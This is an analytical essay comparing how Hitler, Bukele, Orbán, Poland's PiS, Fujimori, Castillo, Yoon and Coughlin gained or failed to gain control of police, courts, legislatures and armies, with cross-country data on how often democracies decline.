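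The Deutscher Bundestag notes that scholars still dispute whether the Enabling Act met the constitution's requirements, and annulling the seats of elected deputies was illegal on most readings. Ryback therefore went too far when he told the radio program This Is Hell! that everything the Nazis did stayed within the constitution. But Hitler needed judges and officials to treat the act as law, and they did. They obeyed him because he was chancellor, as they had obeyed the chancellors before him. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*, the Supreme Court did not challenge the act, and most judges thought they were serving a legitimate government.

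*53 Days* (Ryback 2026) retells the same weeks at book length. In his Washington Monthly review, Christoph Irmscher found mistakes in its details about three people whom Nazis killed. A critic in Book Marks' digest of the book's reviews suspected that Ryback had chosen some episodes because they resemble current American politics. Neither complaint affects the dates of the decrees and votes, which official records confirm.

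The constitutional lawyer Christian Bickenbach, whom the research service quotes, thinks more votes against the Enabling Act would probably not have stopped the Nazis. By 23 March they had the police, the prisons and most state governments. If the Centre Party had voted no, it would have been relying on a police force that Göring controlled. The act made the Nazis' position lawful and permanent.

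### From the civil service to the last rival party

The next takeovers needed only the cabinet. A law of 7 April let it dismiss Jewish and politically suspect civil servants. On 2 May, Nazi squads occupied the trade unions' offices. On his first day as chancellor, Hitler had feared a general strike like the one that helped to defeat a right-wing coup in Berlin in 1920. No strike came, with about six million Germans out of work by early 1933 and many union leaders expecting to survive by keeping quiet.

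The Social Democrats split over a similar choice. In the week before the Reichstag met on 17 May, the government seized the party's offices, newspapers and funds. *Sogenannte „Friedensresolution“ des Reichstags vom 17. Mai 1933* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2024) describes how Frick hinted that imprisoned Social Democrats might die if their colleagues made trouble. The deputies still in Berlin voted for a resolution backing Hitler's foreign policy. Some of them hoped that legal opposition would soften the terror, while the leaders who had fled abroad thought it was time for open resistance. Frick barred the party from all activity on 21 June, and the government formally banned it on 14 July. By then the liberals, the Centre and Hugenberg's Nationalists had dissolved themselves under pressure.

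This looks much like the salami tactics that Che and colleagues model, at least for the parties to the right of the Social Democrats. In a broadcast on his second day as chancellor, which Irmscher quotes in Washington Monthly, Hitler blamed "the Marxist parties" for ruining the country, so the Social Democrats could see that they were targets too. The parties to their right had more reason to feel safe. In March the Centre Party thought it had secured its safety. Hugenberg had been the strongest advocate of banning the Communists, but his own party was gone within five months of his joining the cabinet.

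### The army took eighteen months

All these captures depended on the army not intervening. It stayed out partly from habit and partly because many officers liked what Hitler offered. On 3 February 1933 he told the army's chiefs about his plans for conquest and promised to rearm. But the army still answered to the president under the constitution, as German History in Documents and Images' *The Reichswehr Swears an Oath of Allegiance to Adolf Hitler* explains.

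The Enabling Act left President Hindenburg's powers intact. Article 2 said that the president's rights "remain undisturbed," and Article 5 said the act would lapse if another government replaced the present one. So after 23 March, Hindenburg could still dismiss Hitler, which would end the Enabling Act, and order the army to enforce the decision. Ryback thinks hope of this had already died on 21 March, when Hindenburg appeared beside Hitler at a ceremony in Potsdam. Hindenburg never tried to dismiss him. But two weeks after the ceremony, he insisted on exempting Jewish war veterans from the civil service purge, and Hitler gave way, evidently because he did not think he could defy Hindenburg.

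By 1934 the SA was keeping Hitler from winning over the army's officers. It had several million members, and its leader, Ernst Röhm, wanted it to become the core of a new national army, so the officers regarded it as a threat. Starting on 30 June, the SS killed Röhm, other SA leaders and some of Hitler's old enemies, including Kurt von Schleicher, the general who had been chancellor before him. On 3 July the cabinet passed a law declaring the killings lawful. The army accepted this even though two of the dead were generals. Machiavelli warned rulers about armed helpers strong enough to replace them. The SA was that kind of helper, and Hitler had its leaders killed to satisfy a stronger ally, the army.

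Hindenburg died on 2 August. A law from the day before merged his office with Hitler's, and on the day he died every soldier swore "unconditional obedience" to Hitler by name. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Military Oaths* reports that the military leadership devised the oath, partly to win Hitler's favor and partly to keep some control over how the army would fit into the Nazi state. Hitler wrote to thank Blomberg for it, though generals later said it had been Hitler's idea.

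After becoming chancellor, Hitler gained control of Germany's largest police force in about three weeks, the courts' power over arrests in four, parliament in under eight, and the rival parties in less than six months. The army took eighteen months, and he gained control of it only after he had given the officers what they wanted and President Hindenburg had died. On a strict reading, conversion was complete only then, in August 1934, when nobody was left with the legal power to dismiss him. If Hindenburg would never have used that power, March 1933 is the better date. In either case, voters lost the power to remove Hitler well over a year before the president did.

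### El Salvador: capture by a popular president

Bukele won the presidency in February 2019 with 53 percent of the vote. Voters were tired of gang violence and of the two parties that had governed since the country's civil war. His approval rating in polls has been above 80 percent for most of his time in office.

Bukele's first attempt to use force gained him little. On 9 February 2020 he entered the Legislative Assembly, which other parties controlled, with armed soldiers and police to press the deputies to approve a $109 million loan for his security plan. He sat in the Assembly president's chair, prayed, gave the deputies a week to approve the loan, and left. They did not give in, and the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court ordered him not to use the armed forces in this way. The soldiers had obeyed him, whereas Hitler could not count on the army's obedience in January 1933. But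 Bukele had not decided to shut the Assembly down, and while it stayed open he needed its votes.

In the legislative election of February 2021, Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, won 56 of the 84 seats, exactly the two thirds needed to choose and dismiss senior judges. At its first session, on 1 May, the new Assembly dismissed all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber and the attorney general, Raúl Melara, whose office had been investigating members of his government. The judges ruled that their own dismissal was unconstitutional, but police escorted their replacements into the court building.

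In September 2021 the new judges ruled that a president could run for a second consecutive term, although lawyers had long read the constitution as forbidding it. On 27 March 2022, after gangs killed 87 people in three days, the Assembly declared a state of emergency that suspended several rights, including a prisoner's right to a lawyer. It has kept renewing the measure. Police and soldiers have arrested more than 80,000 people, many of them with no proven link to a gang, and the official murder rate has fallen steeply.

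Bukele won again in February 2024 with about 85 percent of the vote, and his party took 54 of the 60 seats in a smaller Assembly. In January 2025 the Assembly dropped the rule that two successive legislatures had to approve any constitutional amendment. That let the Assembly abolish presidential term limits, lengthen the term from five years to six and end the second round of voting in a single session on 31 July, by 57 votes to 3.

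Bukele is now using the reform to seek a third term. In July 2026 Nuevas Ideas declared him the winner of its internal election, according to La Nación's *Bukele buscará un tercer mandato tras una polémica reforma* (2026). The general election is due on 28 February 2027, and Prensa Libre's *Elecciones en El Salvador 2027* (2026) calls him the favorite. El Mostrador's *Bukele dice que “necesitamos seis años más” en el poder* (2026) quotes him as saying in November, "we need six more years." The state of emergency is still in force. His vice-president told reporters the same month that it will end when the people want it to, according to Europa Press' *El vicepresidente de El Salvador* (2026).

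### Conversion without falling support

Bukele's allies removed the judges two months after a landslide, which counts against the idea that rulers capture courts only when their support begins to slip. They may have been insuring him against a later fall in popularity, as Machiavelli would have advised. Or they may have feared prosecution and wanted to stop Melara's investigations. Either motive could explain the vote and its date, so the timing doesn't show which one was behind it.

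Bukele's support was almost certainly genuine at the time of the first and most important capture, since the votes of 2019 and 2021 came before the emergency. Approval figures since 2022 deserve some caution, because people may be careful about what they tell a pollster when the police can arrest almost anyone. Semana's *¿Bukele para siempre?* (2026) still describes him as very popular, though it also reports growing criticism of his stay in power. Salvadorans who no longer pay gangs for permission to run a shop have a good reason to like him.

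Both leaders used a two-thirds majority in the legislature to take control. Voters gave Bukele his, while Hitler secured his through annulled seats, threats and promises to the Centre Party. The Enabling Act passed 18 days after the German election, and the new Salvadoran Assembly removed the constitutional court's judges within hours of first meeting. Bukele captured the court 23 months after taking office, but he spent nearly all of that time waiting for the legislative election. An observer in either country would have learned more from the number of seats the leader's allies were about to hold than from the leader's speeches.

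Bukele's case provides much less evidence about reversibility. If his support collapsed, Salvadorans would have to vote him out in an election run by a tribunal whose members the Assembly elects, with emergency powers in force and no independent constitutional court to hear complaints. That would be hard, but nobody has had to try. He might leave if he lost, or his officers might refuse to protect him if he tried to stay.

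### Possible speed and unknown frequency

Germany shows that conversion can take weeks rather than years. The Nazi Party, which had won a third of the vote in the last free election, freed itself from parliament in under eight weeks. The two cases also show the steps in enough detail to look for them elsewhere: a leader gets control of the police or the legislature, uses it to disable the courts, and then changes the rules under which anyone could remove him.

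These two cases cannot show how often fast conversion happens. People write about Germany because conversion there was fast and its results were catastrophic, and about Bukele because he succeeded. The two histories would read the same whether half of all leaders who tried this had succeeded or only one in fifty. Hitler and Bukele also had unusual help. Hindenburg's chancellors had been governing through his emergency decrees since 1930, and Papen had already deposed the strongest state government. In El Salvador, the old parties were so discredited that few people defended the judges they had chosen. A leader with the same ambitions might have failed if he had faced a hostile president, been one vote short of two thirds in the legislature, or had police who answered to someone else.

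## Case studies of slow, failed and absent conversion

Viktor Orbán became prime minister of Hungary in 2010 with a two-thirds majority in parliament. Hitler had to pressure the Reichstag for a majority that size, and Bukele waited two years for his. Within three years Orbán's party had chosen most of the constitutional court's judges, but he lost an election in April 2026 and left office. Poland's Law and Justice party took control of the constitutional court even faster and was out of government after eight years. Pedro Castillo in Peru and Yoon Suk Yeol in South Korea lost the presidency because they tried to close down parliament. Charles Coughlin, an American priest with some 30 million radio listeners, never controlled any coercive institution.

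### Hungary: half the votes, two thirds of the seats

Orbán's party, Fidesz, and a small partner won 52.7 percent of the vote in April 2010. Hungary's election law favored the largest party, to make stable governments easier to form, so the coalition got 263 of the 386 seats, or 68.1 percent. Scheppele (2013) told a US government commission that the extra seats mattered because two thirds of Hungary's single-chamber parliament could change anything in the constitution. The one remaining obstacle was a 1995 rule that four fifths of the deputies had to agree before anyone could start drafting a new constitution. The coalition repealed that rule a month into the new term, which also took only a two-thirds vote.

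Fidesz amended the old constitution twelve times in its first year in office and then replaced it. The party drafted the new one in secret, gave parliament a month to debate it and passed it with only its own bloc's votes. It took effect on 1 January 2012, 20 months after an election campaign in which Fidesz had never mentioned changing the whole constitutional system.

The Constitutional Court was an early target. Before 2010, most of the parties in parliament had to agree on a nominee. Fidesz let the majority nominate alone and enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. According to Verfassungsblog's *Restoring Constitutional Justice in Hungary* (2026), it also lengthened the judges' terms from nine years to twelve and abolished their retirement age of 70. By March 2013, Fidesz had picked nine of the fifteen judges. It also reduced the court's powers. Ordinary citizens lost their unrestricted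 right to challenge laws, and the court could not review most tax and budget laws while public debt stayed above half of GDP. When the judges struck down other laws, Fidesz put the same rules into the constitution through its Fourth Amendment of March 2013, which also barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments.

Fidesz cut the retirement age for judges in the ordinary courts to 62 in 2011, which removed hundreds of senior judges at once. The European Union's top court ruled against the change in 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the posts.

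The media took longer. In 2010, OSCE/ODIHR's *Election Assessment Mission Report* called Hungary's media environment "open and pluralistic." A law passed that December set up a Media Council, and Fidesz chose all its members for nine-year terms. The leading daily newspaper, *Népszabadság*, closed in October 2016, and a company close to one of Orbán's friends soon took over its publisher. In late 2018, owners friendly to the government gave more than 400 outlets to a single foundation. The independent station Klubrádió lost its frequency in 2021, and the EU's top court did not rule that this had violated freedom of expression until February 2026 (Wahl 2026, *Hungary*).

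Scheppele's polling data showed support for Fidesz dropping steadily after the 2010 election, but no other party gained, and at least half of voters backed no party. The April 2014 election was an early test of whether losing support could still hurt Orbán. With 44 percent of the vote, Fidesz took 133 of the 199 seats in a smaller parliament, EUobserver reported. It had lost about a sixth of its vote share but kept a two-thirds majority, with no seats to spare. An election law that Fidesz passed in 2011 had redrawn the districts and abolished the second round of voting, in which opponents could have united behind one candidate.

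So within four years Orbán could lose many voters and stay in power. Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele had already concluded in *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* that Fidesz was entrenching "their power, their policies and their people for the foreseeable future."

### How Orbán lost

That judgment held for three more elections. Orbán then lost to Péter Magyar, a Fidesz insider who broke with the party in early 2024 after a scandal over a presidential pardon. Most of the opposition vote moved to Magyar's party, Tisza. According to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026), Tisza won 53.18 percent of the vote and 141 seats on 12 April 2026, against 38.61 percent and 52 seats for Fidesz, on a record turnout of 79.56 percent. Orbán conceded that night.

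An election law that rewards the largest party protects a government only while it is the largest party. Fidesz had won two thirds of the seats with 44 percent of the vote when it faced several rivals. The same system later gave Tisza, by then its one large rival, 71 percent of the seats for 53 percent of the vote.

Fidesz's other protections had a similar weakness, because they depended on the party keeping at least a third of parliament. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Assessment of the Judicial Reform* (2023) pointed out that the president of the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, could stay in office indefinitely if a third of the deputies refused to elect a successor. That would take 67 of the 199 deputies, and Fidesz and the far-right Our Homeland party together now have 58.

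Orbán never asked the police or the army to keep him in office after a defeat, so nobody knows what they would have done. He had made it much harder for voters to remove him, but on a strict definition he never completed conversion.

### What Magyar has and hasn't undone

Tisza won the election, but Fidesz's appointees still ran most of the institutions that could check a government. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Hungary's Democratic Transition Faces a Structural Obstacle* listed 33 senior officials whom the old majority had appointed. If they all served out their terms, 32 would still be in office after two years, 16 after five, and seven in 2035. Péter Polt, the president of the Constitutional Court and Orbán's former chief prosecutor, had a term running to 2037.

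On election night Magyar called on eight of the most important office holders to resign. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *The removal of high public office holders* (2026) lists them as the president of the republic, the chief prosecutor, and the heads of the Constitutional Court, the Kúria, the courts' administrative office, the audit office, the competition authority and the Media Council. He gave them until 31 May.

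Parliament removed some of those who stayed. On 13 July it passed the Seventeenth Amendment to the constitution, which immediately ended President Tamás Sulyok's term and restored the age limit of 70 for constitutional judges. Four judges, including Polt, lost their seats. According to The Bulwark's *What Does Hungary's New President Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?*, a Hungarian president has no absolute veto, so Sulyok could do little to stop the amendment. The Constitutional Court couldn't rule on its content because Fidesz had taken away that power in 2013.

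In August parliament elected as president András Baka, whom Orbán had ousted as head of the Supreme Court in 2011 (Hallam, *Hungary's parliament elects Orban critic as new president*, 2026). The chief prosecutor resigned in July, and by early November the head of the media authority had also left (The Straits Times, *Hungary's governing party backs nominee for chief prosecutor*, 2026). The police had arrested two of Orbán's former ministers and the former head of the central bank on corruption charges. On 3 November parliament installed a new chief prosecutor, Péter Fejes (Euronews, *Hungary appoints new prosecutor for anti-graft drive after Orbán fall*, 2026).

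The repair is incomplete. Fidesz alone had nominated and elected eleven of the constitutional judges sitting in May, and the age limit left at least seven of them in place. The Straits Times does not list the head of the Kúria among the officials removed. The amendment lets judges start the process of recalling him, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026), which opposes the changes. Wahl reports that in July the European Commission still found few prosecutions and final judgments in high-level corruption cases. Parliament cannot quickly replace Fidesz's local networks or its allies in the media by a vote.

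All this depended on a fairly narrow margin. According to Pieńkowski (2026), in *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections*, it takes 133 seats to change the constitution or the about 60 laws that govern the main institutions. With nine fewer seats, Magyar would still have become prime minister, but he would have needed Fidesz or the far right to agree to each removal.

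Magyar now has much the same power Orbán had in 2010, and some of his reforms also hurt his rivals. Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026) describes a two-term limit for prime ministers that counts terms back to 1990, which permanently bars Orbán from the post, and a twelve-year limit for members of parliament that affects the opposition most. Human Rights Watch agrees that Fidesz's appointments needed reversing, but said the plans to remove Sulyok and Polt lacked "due process safeguards," as quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Magyar's constitutional overhaul tests Hungary's path from Orbán era*. Verfassungsblog had warned in May that nobody had tested whether European law allows a lower age limit to correct earlier court-packing.

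But the same amendment also restored the Constitutional Court's full jurisdiction and its right to choose its own president, and reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority to change. A government trying to escape control would not normally do that. The better test will come when the court rules against Magyar on something he cares about.

### Poland: a shallower capture that is harder to repair

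Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) started with much less power. In October 2015 it won 37.6 percent of the vote and 235 of the 460 seats in the lower house, enough to pass laws but far too few to change the constitution. The president, Andrzej Duda, was an ally, however.

PiS got control of the Constitutional Tribunal by breaking the rules. The outgoing parliament had elected five new judges, but President Duda refused to swear any of them in. On 2 December 2015 the new majority elected five of its own, and Duda swore in four of them that night and the fifth a week later. The Tribunal upheld three of the five earlier appointments, but PiS ignored the ruling. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, mistakenly say that the Supreme Court had upheld the earlier appointments. After more vacancies, Julia Przyłębska became the Tribunal's president in December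 2016, 13 months after the government took office, and from then on the Tribunal gave the government little trouble.

The party took control of public broadcasting sooner. A law of January 2016 let the treasury minister hire and fire the heads of public radio and television without going through the independent media councils, and dozens of journalists and editors lost their jobs over the following months. Private television and most newspapers remained outside the party's control.

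In October 2023 PiS was still the largest party, with 35.4 percent, but three opposition groups together won 248 seats. Donald Tusk became prime minister in December, and the PiS government left office peacefully.

Tusk's government took back public television within a week. It fired the managers under company law, bypassing the body that PiS had set up to appoint them. Many lawyers who disliked PiS thought this was illegal or close to it. Taking back the courts has been much slower. Parliament passed two bills in 2024 to overhaul the Constitutional Tribunal, but Duda sent them for review to the Tribunal, whose members stood to lose their seats. The captured Tribunal kept sitting, while the government stopped publishing its rulings in 2024 and refused to obey them.

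Overriding a presidential veto takes three fifths of the votes, which is 276 if everyone attends, and the coalition had 248. It planned to wait for Duda's term to end. But in June 2025 Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported, won the presidency with 50.9 percent of the vote. He vetoed more than a dozen bills before the end of the year and vetoed more in 2026. His term runs until August 2030, well after the parliamentary election due in 2027.

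PiS held power for half as long as Orbán and never amended the constitution, yet its capture of the courts has been harder to undo, mostly because of how many seats each winner got. Magyar won enough to rewrite the constitution that protected his opponents' appointees. Tusk didn't, so he has to persuade an unwilling president or break the law to restore the rule of law. Bianchi and colleagues think breaking the law would make another democratic decline more likely, and such declines are already common after recoveries.

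### Peru, 1992 and 2022

Two Peruvian presidents, thirty years apart, announced on television that they were dissolving Congress and reorganizing the courts. The constitution did not allow either to do it that way, and each had only a minority of seats in Congress.

President Alberto Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress on the night of 5 April 1992. Soldiers surrounded the building and detained several politicians, and the heads of the armed forces declared their support. Within weeks Fujimori had dismissed most of the Supreme Court. Polls taken soon after the takeover found that about 80 percent of people approved. Peru was suffering from the Shining Path insurgency and the aftermath of hyperinflation, and most Peruvians despised Congress and the judges.

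He still faced limits. Foreign governments suspended aid, and under pressure from the Organization of American States he held an election for a new Congress that November. A group of officers tried and failed to overthrow him the same month. But his allies won a majority in the new Congress, which wrote a constitution that let him run again. He stayed in power until November 2000, falling after a leaked video showed his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribing an opposition congressman.

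Shortly before noon on 7 December 2022, President Pedro Castillo of Peru announced that he was dissolving Congress. Congress was due to vote that afternoon on removing him, and many observers doubted that his opponents had the 87 votes they needed. About 30 percent of Peruvians approved of him, and he had appointed more than 70 ministers in under 17 months. Several ministers resigned immediately after the announcement. The armed forces and the police issued a joint statement refusing to support any breach of the constitution. Congress ignored the dissolution, met early and removed him with 101 votes. His own police escort detained him on the way to the Mexican embassy, about two hours after the announcement. In November 2025 a court sentenced him to more than eleven years in prison.

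Fujimori's popularity may not fully explain why he won, because he had also secured loyal commanders beforehand. In December 1991 he had appointed a loyal general, Nicolás Hermoza, to command the army, and Montesinos had spent well over a year placing friendly officers in key posts. Castillo had made no comparable preparations. Popularity and military support went together in both cases, so comparing the two can't separate their effects, and each probably helped the other. According to Singh, officers back the side they expect to win, and public support makes a president look likely to win.

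### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. His approval rating was around 20 percent, and opposition parties held 192 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly. Unlike Castillo, he had arranged for soldiers to take part. A decree banned all political activity, including the assembly's. Police closed the gates, and special forces landed by helicopter before midnight. Other troops went to the election commission's offices.

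The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all the assembly's members demands it, which meant 151 votes. Lawmakers climbed over the fence while aides piled furniture against the doors and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers. A crowd gathered outside. At about 1 a.m. the 190 members who had got in, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The motion would have failed if the police and soldiers had kept out another 40.

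They could have done so. The soldiers were armed and well trained, and they broke windows to get inside, but they did not fire and mostly avoided hurting anyone. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag people out. Kwak did not do this. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, of the capital defense command, testified that he had received a similar order and told the troops coming to reinforce him to stop before they reached the assembly. Yoon denied ordering the removal of lawmakers. The troops left after the vote, and Yoon gave in at about 4:30 a.m., six hours after he had begun.

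The assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024. In January his armed security service still obeyed him and turned back the first attempt to arrest him, but it let investigators through twelve days later. The Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025 by eight votes to none. The court said the assembly had been able to vote quickly to end martial law partly because soldiers and police had followed orders half-heartedly. The opposition's Lee Jae-myung won the presidency in June. In February 2026 a Seoul court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison, and he appealed. Trial courts also gave long sentences to his former prime minister and defense minister.

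Unlike Castillo's orders, which reached nobody, Yoon's got troops to the building, but compliance weakened at each step down the chain of command. Commanders who sent troops could still tell themselves that they were obeying. Colonels and sergeants would have had to use force against elected politicians during a vote shown on live television, with a good chance of ending up in court.

### Father Coughlin's audience

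Charles Coughlin had far more persuasive power than Castillo or Yoon, but he held no office outside his church. He was a Catholic priest near Detroit who started broadcasting in 1926 and turned from religion to politics when the Depression came. After the CBS network dropped him in 1931, he bought time from individual stations and built his own network. He supported Franklin Roosevelt at first, but by 1936 he was calling the president a liar controlled by bankers and communists, and he had helped found a party to run against him.

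*Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021) estimates how Coughlin's broadcasts affected Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote. Places that received Coughlin clearly may have differed from others in many ways, such as being closer to big cities. The paper therefore compares counties that would have had equally good reception on flat ground, but where hills and mountains blocked the signal to different degrees. Where the signal was stronger by one standard deviation (a typical difference between counties), Roosevelt's share was about two percentage points lower. Exposure to network stations that didn't carry Coughlin made no such difference.

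Wang's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (American Economic Association, 2021) estimates that Coughlin turned about 28 percent of his listeners against Roosevelt. Studies of other news media typically find persuasion rates between 6 and 20 percent.

Roosevelt still won 46 of the 48 states. The new party's candidate, William Lemke, got less than 2 percent of the vote. Coughlin could make people dislike a president, but he had no seats in Congress to bargain with. He also could not run for president because he was born in Canada.

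The closest Coughlin came to force was the Christian Front, which he helped to form in 1938 and whose members beat up Jews in several cities. In January 1940 the FBI arrested 17 men in New York, most of them members, for plotting to overthrow the government, though no jury convicted any of them. Göring had used his ministry to make similar men auxiliary policemen. Coughlin had no ministry, so the police could still arrest his followers.

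Coughlin still had his audience when he lost his platform. In late 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters adopted a code that kept controversial subjects out of paid programs. Hardly any station would sell him time after that, and he was off the air in 1940. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the government banned his newspaper from the mail under the Espionage Act. On 1 May 1942 his archbishop, Edward Mooney, ordered him to stop everything except his parish work, according to The Mirror News' *A Look Back at the History of Father Coughlin*. Coughlin obeyed. PBS's *The Father Coughlin Story* (2022) reports that many years later he said he could have resisted and "the people would have supported me," but he had lost heart because "my church had spoken."

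Coughlin's influence on opinion outlasted his broadcasts. In the 1940 and 1944 elections, Roosevelt still did about three points worse where Coughlin's signal had been one standard deviation stronger. This lasting influence was of no use to Coughlin, who was working as a parish priest in Royal Oak.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Support at the start | Control of the legislature | Army's stance | Time taken | Outcome |
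|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 2010–26 | 53% of the vote | Two thirds of the seats | Never put to the test | About three years to pick most constitutional judges | Orbán lost the 2026 election, and the winner has removed many of his appointees |
| Poland, 2015–23 | 38% of the vote | Bare majority | Never put to the test | 13 months to control the Tribunal | PiS lost in 2023, and allied presidents still block repair |
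| Peru, 1992 | About 80% approval just after the coup | Minority | Backed Fujimori | One night for Congress, weeks for the top court | Fujimori ruled until 2000 |
| Peru, 2022 | About 30% approval | Minority | Refused | Failed in about two hours | Congress removed Castillo, and a court jailed him |
| South Korea, 2024 | About 20% approval | Minority | Deployed, then held back | Failed in about six hours | The court removed Yoon, and a trial court gave him a life sentence |
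| Coughlin, 1930s | Some 30 million listeners | None | No connection | Never began | Off the air in 1940 and silent from 1942 |

Fujimori took control with the army's support, despite lacking a legislative majority. Orbán had a legislative majority and didn't need the army. Castillo had neither and failed, as did Yoon, whose control of the army was only nominal. These cases suggest that a leader needs either the army's support or a legislative majority, but they are too few to establish more than a pattern worth checking. Germany and El Salvador also fit this pattern.

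Leaders who use force also find out quickly whether they have succeeded. Fujimori, Castillo and Yoon all largely knew within a day. Leaders who use the law may wait years, as Orbán did for sixteen, to learn whether their changes would survive a loss of support.

### Why successes mislead about speed and frequency

Histories of successful leaders such as Hitler and Bukele leave out those who tried and failed, which also makes conversion look faster than it is. Suppose that 100 leaders each need one year to complete conversion, another 100 each need eight years, and any leader who hasn't finished has a one in five chance each year of losing power. About 80 of the fast group will finish, but only about 17 of the slow group, because they have to survive eight years of risk. A historian who studies only the 97 successes, and describes each one accurately, will still find that more than four in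 five took one year and that the average was just over two years. Across all 200 leaders, the average time needed is four and a half years, and fewer than half succeed.

Whether a conversion looks irreversible also depends on when it is studied. A list of irreversible conversions made in 2022 could easily have included Orbán, who had just won his fourth election in a row with two thirds of the seats. Bukele's case may look just as different in ten years.

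Adding some famous failures to the list helps only a little, because the failures that become famous tend to be dramatic. Roosevelt's attempt to change the Supreme Court was much quieter. In February 1937, after a landslide re-election and with his party holding about three quarters of the Senate, he asked Congress for the power to appoint up to six more justices to a court that kept striking down his laws. Many senators from his own party opposed the plan, and in July the Senate sent it back to committee by 70 votes to 20. Roosevelt probably didn't want to make himself irremovable, but a count of attempts should still include his, because leaving out cases where a popular leader's own party stopped him makes courts look easier to capture than they are.

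The remedy is to choose cases by their starting conditions. A study would list every leader who took office in a given period, record how many legislative seats they held, who commanded the armed forces and the state of the courts on their first day, and then follow all of them, including the many who never tried to take control of these institutions.

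## Cross-country data on how often, how fast and in what order institutions are captured

Most elected leaders never do serious damage to the institutions that could remove them. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Populist Harm to Democracy* (2018) found that, among leaders who took office in democracies after 1990, about 24 percent of populists and 6 percent of others caused a measurable loss of democracy. The study comes closer than most to following every leader from the first day in office, regardless of what they went on to do.

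### How many leaders try

The institute identified 46 populist leaders or parties that governed 33 democracies between 1990 and 2018. It called them populist if they claimed to speak for a "true people" whom elites and outsiders were working against, and held that nothing should constrain that people's will. It measured damage to democracy with Polity IV, a database that scores how democratic countries are from −10 to 10, and counted any fall of a point or more.

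Other measures give higher figures. By Freedom House's ratings, 15 of 45 populist governments elected between 1990 and 2014 significantly curtailed civil liberties and political rights. More than half of populist leaders amended or rewrote their constitutions, and many of these changes extended term limits or weakened checks on the executive. Polity also missed some cases. Its score for Hungary had not fallen by 2017, four years after Fidesz had picked most of the constitutional judges. So the share of populists who attempted some kind of capture is probably between a quarter and a half.

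Part of the gap between populists and other leaders comes from how populists are defined. They are defined as leaders who think nothing should stand in the people's way, and that belief already inclines a leader to attack the courts. Researchers who label leaders years later may also notice this belief more easily in those who did attack the courts.

Baturo and Tolstrup's broader list has 495 takeovers by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019, in dictatorships as well as democracies. Estimating the share of leaders who carried out a takeover also requires a count of those who had the chance. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* gives 1,780 leaders for the years 1945 to 2015, of whom 1,472 entered office by regular means and 308 by irregular ones such as coups. Dividing 279 by 1,780 gives 16 percent. The true share should be lower because the takeovers come from a period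 31 years longer. Including leaders who tried and failed would raise it, if the list omits them.

A third estimate comes from country-level data. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg asks several thousand experts to score countries on hundreds of features, and combines some of the scores into an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) uses this index to identify episodes of *autocratization*, meaning a substantial and sustained decline in democratic institutions. An episode begins when the index drops by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. Between 1900 and 2019, 96 episodes began over the 4,374 country-years in which democracies were at risk of one, a rate of 2.2 percent a year.

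The rate since 1993 is closer to 2.7 percent, so the chance that a decline begins during a four-year term is about 10 percent. Soldiers or other outsiders started some of these declines. In *Post–Cold War Democratic Declines*, a debate published by Aydın-Düzgit, Daly and colleagues (2019), Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg attribute more than two thirds of the episodes since 1994 to elected incumbents. The chance that a leader starts one during a four-year term is therefore about 7 percent.

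All of these figures are far below half, though they rest on different definitions and none is exactly the share of elected leaders who ever attempt a takeover. Elected leaders in general do not usually turn persuasion into control. Populists probably don't either, though they are much more likely to.

A democracy with no decline on record may also have been lucky in its leaders. *Autocratic Counterfactuals* (van Lit, 2026) compares such a country to a driver who never wears a seatbelt and has never had an accident. Van Lit matched 50 declines led by elected incumbents with countries that did not decline and whose institutions were similar in all respects but one. He ran 21 such comparisons, each isolating a different factor. Lower ideological polarization consistently reduced the odds that a decline would begin, but no single formal institution did, including independent courts.

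Boese and colleagues had found the opposite about courts, which were correlated with resistance to both the start of a decline and its completion. Van Lit's matching is better evidence of causation than a correlation, but with only 50 episodes it could easily miss a modest effect. It also covers only whether a decline begins, and courts may matter a good deal afterwards even if they do little to discourage a leader from trying.

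### Once a decline is under way

Once a decline has begun, however, democracy usually breaks down. Boese and colleagues found that of the 84 episodes that had ended by 2019, only 19, or 23 percent, left the country a democracy. The others ended in *democratic breakdown*, the point at which a country no longer meets the minimum standard of electoral democracy. They code a breakdown when a country becomes a closed autocracy, or when it becomes an electoral autocracy, where multiparty elections are not free and fair, and either holds at least one election or spends at least five years as one.

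The figure of roughly one survivor in five depends heavily on the coding. *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) counts 7 survivors among 69 completed episodes, and *Disruption or Erosion?* (Walz) counts 6 among about 80. All these figures come from versions of the same dataset and cover nearly the same period, so most of the difference must come from how each version defines an episode and its outcome. Experts also disagree about particular countries. V-Dem's scores put Hungary among the broken-down democracies by 2019, while Polity's showed no decline there as of 2017.

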